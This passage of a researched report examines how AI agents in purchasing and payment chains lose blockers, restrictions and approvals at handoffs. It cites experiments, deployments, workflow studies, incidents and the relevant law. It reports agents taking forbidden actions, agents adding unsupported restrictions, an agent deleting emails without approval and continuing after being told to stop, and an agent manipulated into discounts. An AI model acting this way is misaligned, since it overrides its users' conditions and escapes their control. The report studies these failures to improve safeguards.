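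The chains also differ in length. The laptop request goes through three handoffs, so results after 100 rounds of translation have little bearing on it. The three best models made critical errors within four edits in 13% to 24% of runs, which is a closer comparison. But those edits reorganize files of several thousand tokens, which is much harder than copying a short order. Summarizing a long exchange with a supplier might be as hard as those edits, or harder.

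Text scores also do not weight conditions more heavily than other content. An agent can keep all the facts of a request and still lose the requirement that forbids the order. Other experiments measure this failure directly.

A firm could estimate its own error rates by sending sample requests through its chain of agents and scoring each field of the result. It would count a wrong bank account as a complete failure, however small the change in the text, and a reworded description as no error. It would need many samples, because serious errors are rare enough for a small test to miss. If 5% of purchases had a serious error, a test of 20 would still find none about 36% of the time.

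## Experiments on conditions and restrictions passed between agents

To test whether a model still follows a restriction after a handoff, researchers choose the restriction in advance, have one model pass it to another, and record what the second model does. They can then score the action as well as the text.

### Blockers that lose their force

Sun and colleagues divide each test into three steps. A reviewer with access to the full policy identifies the blocker. A second model call turns the review into a handoff, which contains text, a recommended action and several status fields. An executor then chooses an action from a fixed list. The executor sees the handoff, the goal and notes on matters such as deadlines, but not the policy or the true state of approvals.

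The main experiment covers 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer detected the blocker in all of them, so every failure occurred later. None of the tasks involves a payment.

In the vendor-summary example, the reviewer's finding contains all four fields of a blocker: nobody may send the summary, security approval is missing, whoever grants that approval can remove the blocker, and the agent may request approval in the meantime. Approval is still needed after redaction because the document still contains non-public controls. In the handoff, only the missing approval is still recognizable, and the recommended action has changed to sending the summary.

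The executor in this example followed its instructions. Sun and colleagues had told executors to treat the handoff as authoritative, to take the permitted alternative if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, and not to stop work for caveats alone. The results therefore show what happens when an agent trusts its handoff.

The experiment's two main measures are deactivated handoffs and forbidden actions. A handoff counts as deactivated if it omits the blocker, turns it into a caveat, or leaves out details the blocker needs to work. Forbidden actions are those the original policy rules out, regardless of what the handoff contains.

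| How the handoff treats the blocker | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passes it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval for a later agent to settle (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarizes it several times (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Turns it into a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Puts a deadline first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
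| Cites an earlier approval or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Shortens it but keeps a fixed structure (schema-preserving compression) | 27.8% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered about as much as the treatment. Across all conditions, including those that passed the blocker on directly, the share of episodes with forbidden actions ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning. Reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share was lower without it, at 43.1%. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4 took forbidden actions in 17.6% of episodes with reasoning and in none without it.

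Sun and colleagues also compared increasingly severe compression, with 48 episodes at each level. A light summary deactivated 25.0% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff with two simulated steps deactivated all blockers, and 54.2% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. With three or four steps, about 80% of episodes did. The longer versions also stressed that everyone agreed on delivery, so the number of steps may not explain the increase. In all these multi-step tests, a single model response contained all the steps, so no separate agents exchanged messages.

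### Why a damaged handoff may still lead to a safe action

Multihop compression deactivated more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One likely reason is that some damaged handoffs still contain a permitted alternative. In the "restart state" condition, the blocker was deactivated in half of the handoffs, but all of them kept the permitted alternative, and only 1.4% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Schema-preserving compression lost the alternative in 2.8% of handoffs and led to no forbidden actions. In the groups of conditions where more than a third of handoffs lost the alternative, about 30% of episodes ended in a forbidden action.

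In the laptop request, the instruction "Ask security for its review, then order" leaves out who must approve and that ordering now is forbidden. A strict scorer would mark it incomplete, but a purchasing agent that followed it would still act correctly.

Ownership deferral can also give the executor a reason to act, because a note from an earlier agent may look like an authorization. A very short summary is more likely just to omit the approval. This explanation is unproven because Sun and colleagues report the lost fields for ownership deferral only in combination with those for four other conditions.

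The ranking may not hold in other systems. Sun and colleagues repeated some tests in AutoGen and LangGraph, two frameworks for building systems of agents. In AutoGen, multihop compression and ownership deferral each led to forbidden actions in 75% of episodes. In LangGraph, multihop compression led to them in 87.5% of episodes and ownership deferral in 62.5%. Each percentage comes from only eight episodes. Schema-preserving compression again led to no forbidden actions in either framework.

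### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies on the same 64 damaged handoffs, giving each handoff to two executors. Without a remedy, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs and recognized the blocker in 6.2%.

The first remedy restored all four fields of the blocker from the original record. Recognition rose to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell to 0%. The remedy also replaced the recommended action, which alone could have produced the improvement. However, the executors still chose no forbidden actions when Sun and colleagues left out the permitted alternative, which also removed the new recommendation.

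Some of the four fields reduced forbidden actions more than others. In a related test with newly written handoffs, Sun and colleagues restored one field at a time. Restoring the stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%. Restoring the permitted alternative cut it to 10.9%, and restoring the responsible authority cut it to 21.9%. Restoring the unmet condition, the equivalent of "security review outstanding", cut it only to 73.4%.

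The second remedy left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check whether it had authorization. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, and to 0% with a stricter prompt, a simulated permission lookup, or an instruction to request human approval. But 95.3% of the handoffs remained deactivated.

The unrepaired record can still mislead the next agent that uses it. Suppose the laptop handoff describes the security review as a formality, but the purchasing agent holds the order because its prompt requires it to check for approval. If another agent without that prompt later uses the same handoff for a repeat order, it has no reason to wait. Sun and colleagues make this argument but did not test it, since no handoff in their experiment went beyond the executor.

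Similarly, an auditor who sampled only the actions taken after the authorization check would find that more than 98% were permitted and might conclude that the handoffs worked. But the handoffs listed correct actions without the conditions that justified them, and often without the name of whoever was supposed to give approval. Protection would also depend entirely on one prompt, which a later software update could remove.

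Repairing the handoff avoids these problems, but it requires a reliable source for the missing fields. Sun and colleagues took them from the task's fixed record. A firm would need something like the separate record of requirements that Li and colleagues propose.

### Restrictions on the use of information

Besides forbidding an action, a restriction can limit who may receive a fact or how confidently it may be stated. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call phrases that express such limits "boundary markers". They wrote 36 short scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and customer support, containing 72 markers of four kinds: limits on the audience, bans on disclosure, statements that someone shared a fact in private, and hedges such as "not confirmed".

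A language model scored how well each marker survived the handoff. It gave 1 if the marker was preserved, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was absent. It scored the facts needed for the task the same way. On 100 items that people had also labelled, the model agreed with their labels 92% of the time.

Without a strict length limit, the average marker score was 0.954 for GPT-5-mini, 0.915 for Qwen3-32B and 0.880 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the handoff had to be one sentence of at most 25 words, the scores fell to 0.690, 0.557 and 0.580, and between 25% and 39% of the markers disappeared completely. None of the facts disappeared, and they still scored at least 0.97.

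Lack of space does not fully explain the drop, since a 40-word limit reduced Qwen3-32B's marker score to 0.711 even though the original transcripts averaged only 29 words. Labeling a restriction "instructions" instead of "context" in the transcript did not reliably help.

Under the 25-word limit, hedges scored 0.482 with GPT-5-mini and 0.375 with DeepSeek-R1-32B, while audience restrictions scored above 0.8 with both. In a purchase, losing a hedge could turn "delivery in May, not confirmed" into "delivery in May", and the order might then depend on a date the supplier never agreed to.

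Wang and colleagues also tested chains of three handoffs. When later agents retrieved only part of what earlier agents had stored, the average marker score fell by 0.381 between the first and third handoffs with GPT-5-mini and by 0.277 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Leaks of private information did not rise steadily, because the private fact was sometimes lost in later handoffs along with its restriction. As in the tests by Sun and colleagues, the result could be acceptable even when the record was damaged.

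### Vague and explicit wording

Wang and colleagues then kept the private fact in the handoff and changed only the wording of the restriction. They used 12 scenarios with four versions of the follow-up task, for 48 runs with each combination of wording and model. The table shows the number of runs in which the model disclosed the fact in its original words or a listed equivalent.

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
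|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The fact "is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A second judge that also counted paraphrases found more leaks, but the largest drop was still between "use discretion" and the polite request. Polite wording did little harm as long as it made clear what the agent should avoid. In the laptop request, "please consider holding the order until the review is complete" would probably work better than "take care with security".

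This does not contradict the finding that softened blockers fail. In the study by Sun and colleagues, executors were told not to treat caveats as binding, and many of their handoffs recommended the forbidden action. Wang and colleagues changed only the strength of the restriction.

Access to the original text did not always prevent a leak. When a single agent read the full transcript with all its markers, it disclosed the private fact in 20 of 48 runs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the agent received a handoff that contained the fact and an explicit restriction, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in two runs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in one. A stronger model that read the transcript directly leaked the fact in only one of 48 runs. A firm that attaches the original request to every handoff may therefore still need to state separately which conditions apply to each agent, at least with weaker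 models.

### Lists of permitted recipients

The most effective remedy in *Facts Without Rules* was an audience allowlist, a field attached to each fact that names who may receive it. The agent had instructions to mention a fact only if the intended reader was on the list. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B then leaked nothing in 48 runs each and completed every task. Qwen3-32B leaked in four of its 48 runs, compared with 36 with no restriction.

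Other remedies were less effective. When the only safeguard was an instruction in prompts and templates to make careful handoffs, GPT-5-mini leaked in 58 of 288 runs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 42. Software that deleted forbidden phrases prevented all exact leaks, but some outputs still revealed the substance. For example, one no longer named a medical condition but said the request was "health related". Two outside annotators reviewed a sample of 130 outputs from this test and agreed on ten leaks.

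The allowlist worked because it was correct. Wang and colleagues had built it from their own annotations, so no model had to extract the restrictions from a conversation. When they reversed the permissions, leaks rose to 44 of 48 runs with GPT-5-mini and 38 with DeepSeek-R1-32B, about as many as with no restriction. A misspelled field name alone caused 23 and 18 leaks, respectively. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in digitally signed lists of requirements, which can contain errors made before signing.

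The models leaked less often when fewer labels were wrong. With 5% of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in two runs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in three. With 30% wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15 runs, respectively, and the share of tasks completed fell to about 91% and 87%. Some wrong labels allowed a forbidden disclosure, while others blocked a fact that the task needed.

A purchasing system could use the same kind of field for conditions, such as "order permitted: no, until security review is complete", but the allowlist tests did not cover permissions that change.

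### Facts that determine which rule applies

A handoff can leave a rule intact but lose the fact that triggers it. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested this with simulated bank customers. Agents had to check each customer's identity and possible links to money laundering, then decide whether to approve the account or escalate the case. Every agent had the bank's full policy in its prompt.

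Li and Wang compared a single agent, a fixed chain of three agents (intake, research and decision), and an orchestrator with specialist subagents. In the two multi-agent designs, each agent saw only its own tool results and what another agent had written for it. The figures below cover cases in which a fact one agent discovered had to pass through two handoffs before another agent acted on it.

| Model | Single agent | Chain of three | Orchestrator with subagents |
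|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 facts lost | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros follow from the definition, because it has no handoff at which to lose a fact. They are not evidence that it used every fact correctly.

With Qwen2.5-32B, the orchestrator design was better than the single agent at finding relevant facts but worse at using them. It found them in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent, but then lost them in 22 of those 27, leaving five.

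The losses made agents too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. In one group of cases, the customer's company had a hidden owner. Agents in the orchestrator design found the owner in ten of 25 runs but lost this fact in eight of those ten, and no agent then screened the owner. In another group, the customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position requires extra checks, but a different date of birth and nationality. The agents established that they were different people in 16 of 25 runs but lost this finding in 14 of those 16, so the case looked unresolved and they escalated it unnecessarily. Similarly, a legitimate purchase could be delayed if agents lose the fact that its security review is complete.

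These percentages are based on few cases. GPT-4.1-mini's one loss in 18 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 27%, so its apparent reliability is uncertain. Software checked whether each fact had survived by searching every handoff for specified terms, so it may have counted some reworded facts as lost.

Only eight of the models' 596 runs finished the case, escalated correctly and avoided serious policy violations. Li and Wang acknowledge that they have not shown the effect in leading models or outside identity and money-laundering checks, and that better prompts might reduce it. Both models are also old by current standards, so the 85% figure does not predict the error rate of a modern purchasing system.

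### Approvals and restrictions that appear from nowhere

Handoffs can also add permissions and restrictions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied compaction, in which an agent replaces most of its history with a summary and continues from that. The next instance of the agent did not see the original request. Each task had a ledger of what the agent could do and which approvals it needed, so Chu could check the summaries against it.

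Such errors were uncommon. In one set of new test tasks, two AI readers found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. They found false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The readers saw only summaries that software had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

The rare false approvals could still lead to unauthorized actions. In one task, a person approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary kept the approval but left out the withdrawal, and the next instance renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false approval with neutral text, the instance renamed the folder in none of four runs. Across two sets of tests, this replacement cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a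 smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

Removing unsupported restrictions had less effect. In the main planned test, the next instance requested confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 without the restriction, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of these restrictions arose after the agent asked for approval of the wrong target and the system refused. With the restriction deleted, the next instance still wasn't told which target was allowed. Stating the correct permission, including the target, prevented most of the requests.

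Clearer wording in the system prompt also prevented many of the unsupported restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for approvals that the ledger did require hardly changed. This wording is safe only if every required approval is written down. If a manager knows about a security review but leaves it out of the request, the new sentence could lead the agent to go ahead without the review.

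An agent can also forget who made a claim. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, created 350 pairs of histories, with each pair containing the same claim. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a source such as a third-party report or the agent's own suggestion, and the user never endorsed it. They tested seven models with seven ways of writing long-term memory.

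On average, the models gave too much authority to 17.8% of unendorsed claims. They stored only 26% of such claims, so this affected about two-thirds of those they stored. The problem appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations, and was absent from the other only because it stored no unendorsed claims. Average rates ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

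In purchasing, an emailed claim that a supplier's bank details have changed could be stored as a fact about the supplier's account. The payment agent would then be unable to distinguish the claim from details the firm had verified. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, labeling each claim with its authority reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0%. Success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%, so the reduction did not come from blocking more legitimate work.

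### How closely the tests resemble real purchasing

Most of these experiments use synthetic tasks, which make the correct answer clear but leave out much of ordinary business. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the executors choose from a short list of actions. A real purchasing agent could also reserve stock, accept a cancellable quotation or split an order, and any of these might breach a condition. The permissions in the study's tasks also stay fixed, whereas a real review may finish while another agent is still working from an older handoff.

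Models also did much of the scoring. Sun and colleagues measured deactivation partly through status judgments by the model that had written the handoff. Five other models later assessed 240 handoffs without knowing which treatment each had received. Their majority judgment matched the original score 93% of the time on whether the blocker still worked, but only 65% of the time on whether the responsible authority was still present. The finding that blockers weaken is therefore more reliable than the exact rates at which the responsible authority disappears.

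Tests with material from other sources suggest that the problem also occurs outside specially written scenarios. Wang and colleagues applied their measure to 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an existing, partly synthetic privacy dataset. In short free-text handoffs, the score for restrictions fell to 0.28, while the score for facts stayed at 0.95. A structured format kept the score for restrictions at 0.73.

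Most evidence from real users concerns compaction in programming. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses recorded sessions between people and coding agents, in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as specifications of what to build. The manager's "40 laptops" resembles a specification of what to build, while "no order before the security review" limits how the agent may proceed.

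*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to". The summary omits this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user later tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

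## What is known from systems in use

AI agents already prepare real payments and check real orders. Most public information about them comes from the companies that sell or use them, and these companies mainly report how much work the agents did and how much time they saved.

### Two deployments

Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, reported that one of its agents ran 14 payment batches in five weeks, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. Bacudo's (2026) *Coupa launches largest AI release for procurement teams* attributes all the batches to one customer, but Coupa's wording is unclear on this. The agent only prepares the batches. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves.

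These figures measure volume, not how many payments the approver removed or corrected, or how closely anyone looked at a batch of 171. Coupa gives no error rate for the agent. In *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here*, its technology chief, Lombardo (2026), claims "over 96% accuracy" for the software that reads invoices, but he does not say whether that counts single fields or whole invoices. Even a correctly read invoice may be for a purchase the manager never authorized.

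A different Coupa agent rewrites requests. As Lombardo describes it, a user submits a request, and the agent checks it against company policy, chooses a template and fills in the items and suppliers. It then either publishes the result for suppliers to bid on or sends it to staff with an explanation. In the laptop example, the security review could disappear at this step. Lombardo promises that a human is "always in the loop" but does not say whether that person sees the original request. Coupa's figure of 80% less time per sourcing event is a target.

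The Danish wholesaler Lemvigh-Müller uses a chain of three agents built on technology from SAP, which published an account of the project. The first agent sorts suppliers' emails, the second extracts prices, quantities and delivery dates from PDF order confirmations, and the third compares these with the purchase orders. If everything matches, the process continues automatically. Otherwise, the third agent flags the deviation.

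Lemvigh-Müller sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers, but the agents so far handle only selected supplier inboxes and business areas. About 60% of confirmations arrive as unstructured documents, which would be roughly 105,000 a year if each order had one confirmation. SAP's heading "More than 100,000 order confirmations automated" probably comes from this company-wide figure. SAP says it is too early to measure the full effect on error rates.

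This chain can detect that a supplier has confirmed a higher price before the invoice arrives. It is less likely to detect its own reading errors. If the extraction agent misses a price change and reports the old price, the matching agent finds no deviation and nobody has a reason to open the PDF. Like the three-way match, the chain cannot detect a condition that was lost before the order was created.

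Coupa reports that over 450 customers use its agents in production. This vendor figure doesn't show an adoption rate because it doesn't come from a survey of firms. It also combines agents that do very different jobs, such as splitting hotel bills into room rates and meals, or preparing payments.

### Workflow designs on n8n

Public workflow files show how people connect language models to other software. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 templates for n8n, an open-source platform on which users build automated processes from linked steps. They followed the paths from each language model for up to six steps and recorded whether each path reached an external action, such as sending an email or writing to a database, and what came before the action.

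| Path from the model to an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one path includes human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No human approval, but at least one path includes a logic or validation step | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Only direct paths | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Logic-mediated and direct workflows together make up 68.32% of the templates. Human approval appears in 2.78% of all templates, including those with no external action, and in 3.9% of the 4,268 templates in which a model's output can reach an external action.

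The categories are broad. An external action may be as harmless as adding a row to a spreadsheet, and a logic step may block unapproved orders or just sort messages by topic. A workflow with human approval on one path counts as human-controlled even if another path has none. But Tang and colleagues may also have missed some workflows with human approval, because they accepted only explicit signs of it.

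A workflow file also shows only the design of a process, meaning its steps, their settings and the connections between them. It doesn't show what the model wrote, whether a fallback branch ever ran, or whether the person at an approval step compared the order with the request. It also doesn't show how often anyone has run the template, or whether a firm that copied it added its own approval step. Public templates may include a disproportionate share of tutorials and demonstrations. The study therefore shows that human approval is rare in published designs, which may differ from what firms use for their payments.

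One template in the study tracks invoices. A user uploads an invoice, software converts it to text, and a language model extracts the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks do not fully compare the extracted data with the original invoice. A wrong amount in a valid format could pass if it did not conflict with the database.

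Tang and colleagues could link error handling to a model's output in 684 templates (11.4%). The most common settings retried a failed step or let the workflow continue despite an error. Neither would help with a lost security review, because a step that passes on an incomplete instruction has not technically failed.

### Tables that a model has to retype

A model that passes on a payment file or price list as text has to reproduce every row, which risks copying errors. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) examines this risk in a flight-search agent at AwardWise, where Hoang works.

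In the deployed system, code stores the flight search results, and the model translates a request such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings. Code then applies the filter and sends the rows to the user's screen, so the model never retypes them. For comparison, Hoang rebuilt an earlier design in which the model receives the whole table and writes out the answer, as happens by default in many agent frameworks.

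Hoang ran both designs three times through 24 scripted dialogues with stored flight data. The deployed system gave a fully correct table in 92.3% of turns, and the rebuilt system did so in 45.7%. A turn counted as incorrect if its table had even one wrong value or missing row. With partial credit for partly correct tables, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%.

Table size explained much of the difference. When Hoang asked the same question about the first 5 to 100 rows of the same tables, the rebuilt design's share of correct answers fell from 83% with five rows to 6% with 100. The deployed design made no errors in this test. Another test varied table size and the question's position in the dialogue independently, and position had no detectable effect.

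Mistakes could still carry over from one turn to the next. In one dialogue, the rebuilt design shortened a table of 74 flights to 55. When next asked for the afternoon flights, it listed 45 instead of 11. Of the 99 wrong answers that Hoang examined in the size tests, 96 gave essentially only real flight data, but for the wrong set of flights.

A payment file cut short in this way would contain only valid payments, and each could pass a three-way match. The suppliers left out would not be paid. Code could catch the omission by comparing the number and total of the payments with those of the approved invoices. But in 25 of 943 answers, the rebuilt design corrupted a flight identifier in an otherwise genuine table. The equivalent in a payment file might be a wrong account number, which this check would miss because the count and total would still match.

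A firm can avoid retyping errors by keeping amounts and accounts in a database and letting the model choose only which invoices to pay, but the model can still choose the wrong ones. Of the deployed design's 26 failures, 22 came from wrong filter settings. With payments, the instruction "pay the approved invoices due this week" might become a filter for all invoices due this week. The payment file would then include unapproved invoices, even though every amount and account in it was correct.

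More capable models handled longer tables. GPT-4o-mini began to fail with fewer than ten rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still correct in half of its runs with 198 rows. Newer models may do better, and results for flights may not apply exactly to price lists. Hoang's finding is also about long lists, so it does not help predict whether a short request keeps its conditions.

### Documented incidents

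News coverage does not seem to include a well-documented case in which an AI agent made a wrong order or payment because an instruction changed on its way to the agent. Court files and regulators' records may contain cases the press has not covered.

The closest known incident involves email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Yue said that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction and the agent had lost her instruction, an explanation the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. The case closely resembles the email example in *Lost in Context Compaction*.

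The evidence for this cause is Yue's account, which is incomplete. When another user suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had not worked that part out yet. The incident also involved a single agent that lost an instruction from its own history, not a handoff between two agents.

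In a Stockholm experiment with real purchases, the AI safety company Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini, about $21,000 to run a café. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could take in. If so, Mona lost the record of what it had already bought, while its instructions stayed the same.

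Other losses have come from manipulation or software faults. Anthropic employees talked an AI agent running a vending machine in their office into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты провалили задания*, a Russian report on failures of AI agents, relays a social media post saying that an unnamed shop lost about 40,000 roubles because an AI assistant had written code that let customers reuse discount codes. The assistant had taken its task too literally, but the loss came from an ordinary fault in the finished software.

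### Why such errors may go unrecorded

A firm's usual checks may not catch an altered instruction, as with the €9,600 overpayment for the laptops. Payment software often looks for technical problems instead. Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* lists the problems its agent reports to users, which include rejected payments, spoiled payment documents and files the bank has not acknowledged, but not completed payments for the wrong amount.

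Someone may still notice the overpayment and ask the supplier for a refund. The accounts would then show a credit note, but a pricing error or a return could produce the same entry. To trace the cause, the firm would need the manager's request and a record of every handoff, and it may have kept only the order. With only the order, it could easily blame the manager for an unclear budget or the purchaser for a poor price.

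If the supplier refuses, the case becomes a dispute. According to Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*, many contested purchases by agents will first appear as payment disputes and arguments over what each side can prove. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under some US rules a payment can count as authorized even if the agent exceeded its instructions, so the bank may not record it as unauthorized.

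Public records of the same incident can differ in emphasis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* includes Yue's statement that OpenClaw lost her instruction during compaction. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls the event a malfunction in which the agent ignored her commands and deleted hundreds of emails. That description fits the agent's failure to stop, but someone looking for cases of lost instructions could overlook the record. Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at a technology conference the following week said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

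Firms have little reason to publish mistakes they have found and corrected themselves, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. A firm could learn more from its own records by taking a random sample of completed purchases, including those that passed every check, and comparing each payment with the original request.

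## Legal, accounting and financial consequences of an altered instruction

A firm that has paid €57,600 for its laptops instead of €48,000 can ask the supplier to lower the price or ask its bank to reverse the payment. Contract law determines whether the supplier must agree, and payment law determines whether the bank must. Most of these rules are older than language models, but lawmakers have already dealt with many of the questions because software has placed orders and sent payments for decades. The US rules are especially detailed, but a purchase in euros would usually come under the law of a European country, where the results could differ.

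### Whether the order is binding

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a template for US state legislation. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. This definition is broad enough to include a language model that places orders. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* enacts this rule.

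Section 9 attributes the actions of an electronic agent to the person who uses it. According to the official comments, such a program is a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. The intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The firm therefore could not avoid being bound by the laptop order by arguing that no employee meant to pay €1,200 each. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset limits, but they foresaw that AI might become able to act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

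Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. In the comments' example, a buyer orders 100 widgets and its own system changes the order to 1,000. If buyer and seller had agreed on a procedure to detect such changes and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the altered order, provided the other would have detected the change by following it too. A second rule lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. This rule does not help a firm whose own agent made the mistake.

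The VAT error occurred inside the firm, between the intake agent and the sourcing agent. The supplier received the same order that the firm sent, so an agreed procedure for comparing the two would not have found the error. Section 10 leaves such cases to the general law of mistake. As the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws summarizes that law, a party can avoid a contract over its own mistake if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. The supplier had no reason to think that €1,200 exceeded a budget it had never seen, so the firm would probably have to pay.

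UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person chosen under a procedure the parties agreed on or, without such a procedure, to the person who used the system for that purpose. This applies even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment* starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce.

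Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits that risk. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met: the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected. The article covers programming and transmission errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce an unexpected result. The table applies the second condition to four versions of the laptop order.

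| What the supplier received | Reason to know of the error | Could the firm use article 8? |
|---|---|---|
| An order at €1,200 per laptop, with no mention of a budget | None | Probably not |
| The same order, after an inquiry that gave €48,000 including VAT as the limit | The total exceeds the stated limit | Possibly |
| An order for 400 laptops from a customer with 45 employees | The quantity is implausible | Possibly |
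| An order that should have waited for the security review | None, because the condition was internal | Probably not |

Even in the second and third cases, the firm would have to meet the first condition. The supplier could argue that anyone who buys through a language model should expect it to misread an instruction occasionally. UNCITRAL describes the test as objective, with relevant factors including the type of transaction, trade practice and the parties' earlier dealings. It also notes that AI systems' results can be hard to trace and explain, and article 8 does not settle who has to prove what.

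A firm can reduce this uncertainty in its contracts, for instance by agreeing with suppliers that orders above a certain amount take effect only after a named person confirms them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this kind of business. The European Law Institute, which runs the project, had not approved the May 2026 draft. The firm may also have a claim against the company that supplied its agents, depending on their contract. The model law does not address such claims.

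### Who bears a mistaken payment

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most bank transfers between businesses. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order binds a customer who authorized it or is responsible for it under the law of agency. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure, an order that passes it can also bind the customer "whether or not authorized". For this, the Minnesota Legislature's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* requires the procedure to be commercially reasonable and the bank to prove that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

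The laptop firm's payment agent would normally send its orders through the agreed procedure, so the bank could still charge the firm the full €57,600 even if the firm objected that nobody had authorized more than €48,000. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* describes an exception for some orders that outsiders cause. The exception does not protect a customer if the outsider gained access to the customer's own transmission system, even if the customer was not at fault. An attacker who manipulates the firm's payment agent could well count as having gained that access.

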